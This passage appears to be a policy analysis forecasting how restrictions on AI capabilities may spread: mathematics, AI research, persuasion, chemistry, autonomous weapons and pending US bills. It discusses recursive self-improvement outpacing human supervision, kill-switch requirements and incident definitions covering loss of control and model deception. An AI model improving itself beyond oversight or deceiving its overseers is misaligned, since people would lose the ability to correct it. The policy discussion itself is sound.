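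### Control of mathematical ability as such

A government or company could go further and treat strong mathematical ability as dangerous in itself. A government might require a licence for any model that scores above a certain level in mathematics, or a company might sell the public a model that is weaker at mathematical reasoning. The argument for such restrictions is that nobody can list in advance which theorems will break a code. The US government's statement of 2 December linked the security of communications to the models' general mathematical abilities as well as to particular attacks.

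Removing mathematical ability from a model would be difficult. Wybitul suggests putting sensitive knowledge into separate modules that the developer could switch off for unauthorized users. That idea is untested even for virology, where the knowledge is fairly distinct. Mathematical reasoning is much harder to isolate, because a model also uses it for programming, physics, engineering and finance. A company that weakened it would make its main product worse for millions of customers, who could turn to Chinese open-weight models.

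These drawbacks are a strong argument against restricting mathematical ability in general, and the chance that an American law or a leading developer will do so by the end of 2027 is probably below 5%. Repeated breaks in cryptographic systems from unrelated branches of mathematics would raise that chance, because they would show that a list of forbidden problems gives little protection. A large theft or blackout that investigators traced to a mathematical discovery by AI would also raise it.

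A broader rule could also harm mathematics without mentioning it. If officials delay a model because of what it can do in hacking or biology, mathematicians have to wait for it too. This is considerably more likely than a rule aimed at mathematics, since the government already holds back some releases.

### AI research

AI research is the field most likely to be restricted next. The main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, faster than people can supervise. OpenAI and Anthropic already have capability thresholds for this kind of self-improvement, and Anthropic openly sends some requests about building frontier models to a weaker model.

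The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration.

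METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. With these redactions, Anthropic was restricting dangerous knowledge that it owns. Keeping rivals from going faster may be good for safety, but it also benefits Anthropic's business, so the stated reason is hard to test.

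Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models more than what current ones had done.

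Lawmakers in California want to add binding limits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills from the start of the legislature's new session:

- AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally or release it. State-assigned evaluators would check their work, and the state's emergency office could suspend a model's training, use or release.
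- SB 27 would require monthly, independently verified reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The emergency office could cap the computing power that goes to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate it.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that lawmakers described a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the package.

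An agency could enforce limits on computing power better than a ban on a branch of mathematics, because computing power is easier to measure than intentions and there are few large developers. But companies would have some freedom in how they labelled their work, since a research run and an ordinary product improvement can use the same chips and much the same code. Computing limits also become less effective as methods become more efficient, much as the old speed limits on exported computers did.

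Limits on AI research would burden some of the richest companies in the world, so past experience suggests strong resistance. But some of these companies are now asking for rules. Microsoft's white paper proposes graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, according to Newsweek. A company that supports a rule in general may still oppose a version that slows its own work. There is perhaps a 30% chance that some American law will let officials limit AI research directly by the end of 2027, mostly because of California. A serious accident with a self-improving system would raise that chance sharply, and a federal law that overrides state laws would lower it.

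### Persuasion

Restrictions on persuasion have already eased. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, although the company never claimed that its models had become less persuasive.

A classifier would have great trouble separating harmful persuasion from legitimate persuasion, because the same skills help a doctor's chatbot convince a patient to take medicine, a charity raise money and a student prepare for a debate. American free-speech law protects most political argument, and advertising is a large source of income for several AI developers or their owners. Companies will probably keep forbidding particular uses, such as covert influence campaigns, without limiting their models' ability to persuade. The development most likely to change that would be proof that an AI campaign had changed the result of a national election.

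### Chemistry and materials

Chemistry is already partly restricted, because the leading developers' safeguards cover chemical weapons as well as biological ones. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, showed that a small change can make drug-discovery software propose chemical weapons. Their company's software normally penalised toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

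They did not make any of the molecules, and making them is the harder part. A chemist needs ingredients, equipment and skill, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already controls many of the ingredients. Officials can therefore intervene at a physical step that mathematics lacks.

The case for restricting AI across all of materials science is weak so far. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Most interest in such work is in batteries, chips and solar cells. Some new materials could improve missiles or nuclear equipment, but export control lists already cover many of these by their measurable properties, and a factory still has to produce them. Developers are more likely to add narrow blocks for explosives and a few military materials than to restrict the whole field. The clearest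 reason to go further would be an AI-designed explosive that ordinary people could make from uncontrolled ingredients.

### Autonomous weapons

In most of these cases the government wanted limits and companies or researchers resisted. The reverse has happened in the United States with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

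An international treaty against such weapons is very unlikely by the end of 2027, even though their harm is clear enough and they are easier to recognise than a dangerous theorem. The main customers are the governments that would have to adopt and enforce the treaty, and each fears that its rivals will not comply. The Anthropic dispute also shows the limits of company policy. A developer can refuse a private customer fairly safely, but it may suffer serious harm if it refuses its own government.

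### The bills before Congress

Congress could remove the need to decide on restrictions field by field. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over models | Limits on the pace of AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
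| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Officials could limit growth in capabilities or the resources used to develop them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Officials could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding safety standards | No direct limit |

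The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into research. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and officials could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

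None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have barred new state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, as *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state rules on model development for three years, which could undo much of California's package. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

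A general power to block models would change how restrictions spread, because officials could hold back a model for its skill at cryptanalysis, biology or something nobody has yet worried about without asking Congress to name the field. The definitions would then matter a great deal. In a summary of the July FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a critical safety incident as the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model. Under that definition, merely discovering a weakness in a code would not count as an incident until somebody did great harm with it.

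The argument for a general law is that it would replace private requests with published rules and let courts review decisions. Opponents can answer that broad powers tend to grow, and that an official risks less by blocking a safe model than by approving a dangerous one. Both arguments have merit, but a general law should be compared with current practice, under which the government already influences releases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this process formalised government approval of new models. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act would mostly write the present approach into law.

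Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and neither Chuck Schumer nor President Trump seems in a hurry to pass an AI law. There is perhaps a 15% chance that Congress will pass one of the bills by the end of 2027.

### How far people expect restrictions to go

Most published views on the spread of restrictions are opinions or wishes, and few are numerical forecasts. Several treat cryptography as a precedent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, wrote that "it turns out that we can regulate math", in a post that Mowshowitz reprints. Sam Altman called encryption a special case but said in the same interview that it "points to something much broader". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants governments to define the safe limits of AI development in law during 2027, and the company's president,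 Brad Smith, has called for limits on the most dangerous abilities.

Evan Miyazono went much further, writing that he would believe the US government understood the danger when it required security clearances for "any capabilities research", meaning all work on making AI more capable. Zac Hill, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, called clearances an underrated idea because people readily see why someone doing such work would need one.

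The best reason for such a broad rule is that dangerous abilities develop together. Models became good at hacking and cryptanalysis largely because they became better at programming and reasoning, and a rule against one use does not limit those general skills. Mowshowitz's case for slowing AI development as a whole rests on the same point.

Requiring clearances for capabilities research raises serious practical objections. A clearance screens out people likely to leak or steal secrets, but it doesn't make a model safer or slow a team whose members all pass. A strict rule could also send many of the companies' foreign researchers to rivals abroad. The rule would have to define capabilities research, which can include designing a faster chip, cleaning training data or publishing a theorem about learning.

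A rule this broad is unlikely before the end of 2027, with perhaps a 3% chance. Clearances for the few hundred people at each company with access to the most valuable model weights and research secrets are considerably more likely, because they would cost less and address the theft that officials say they fear.
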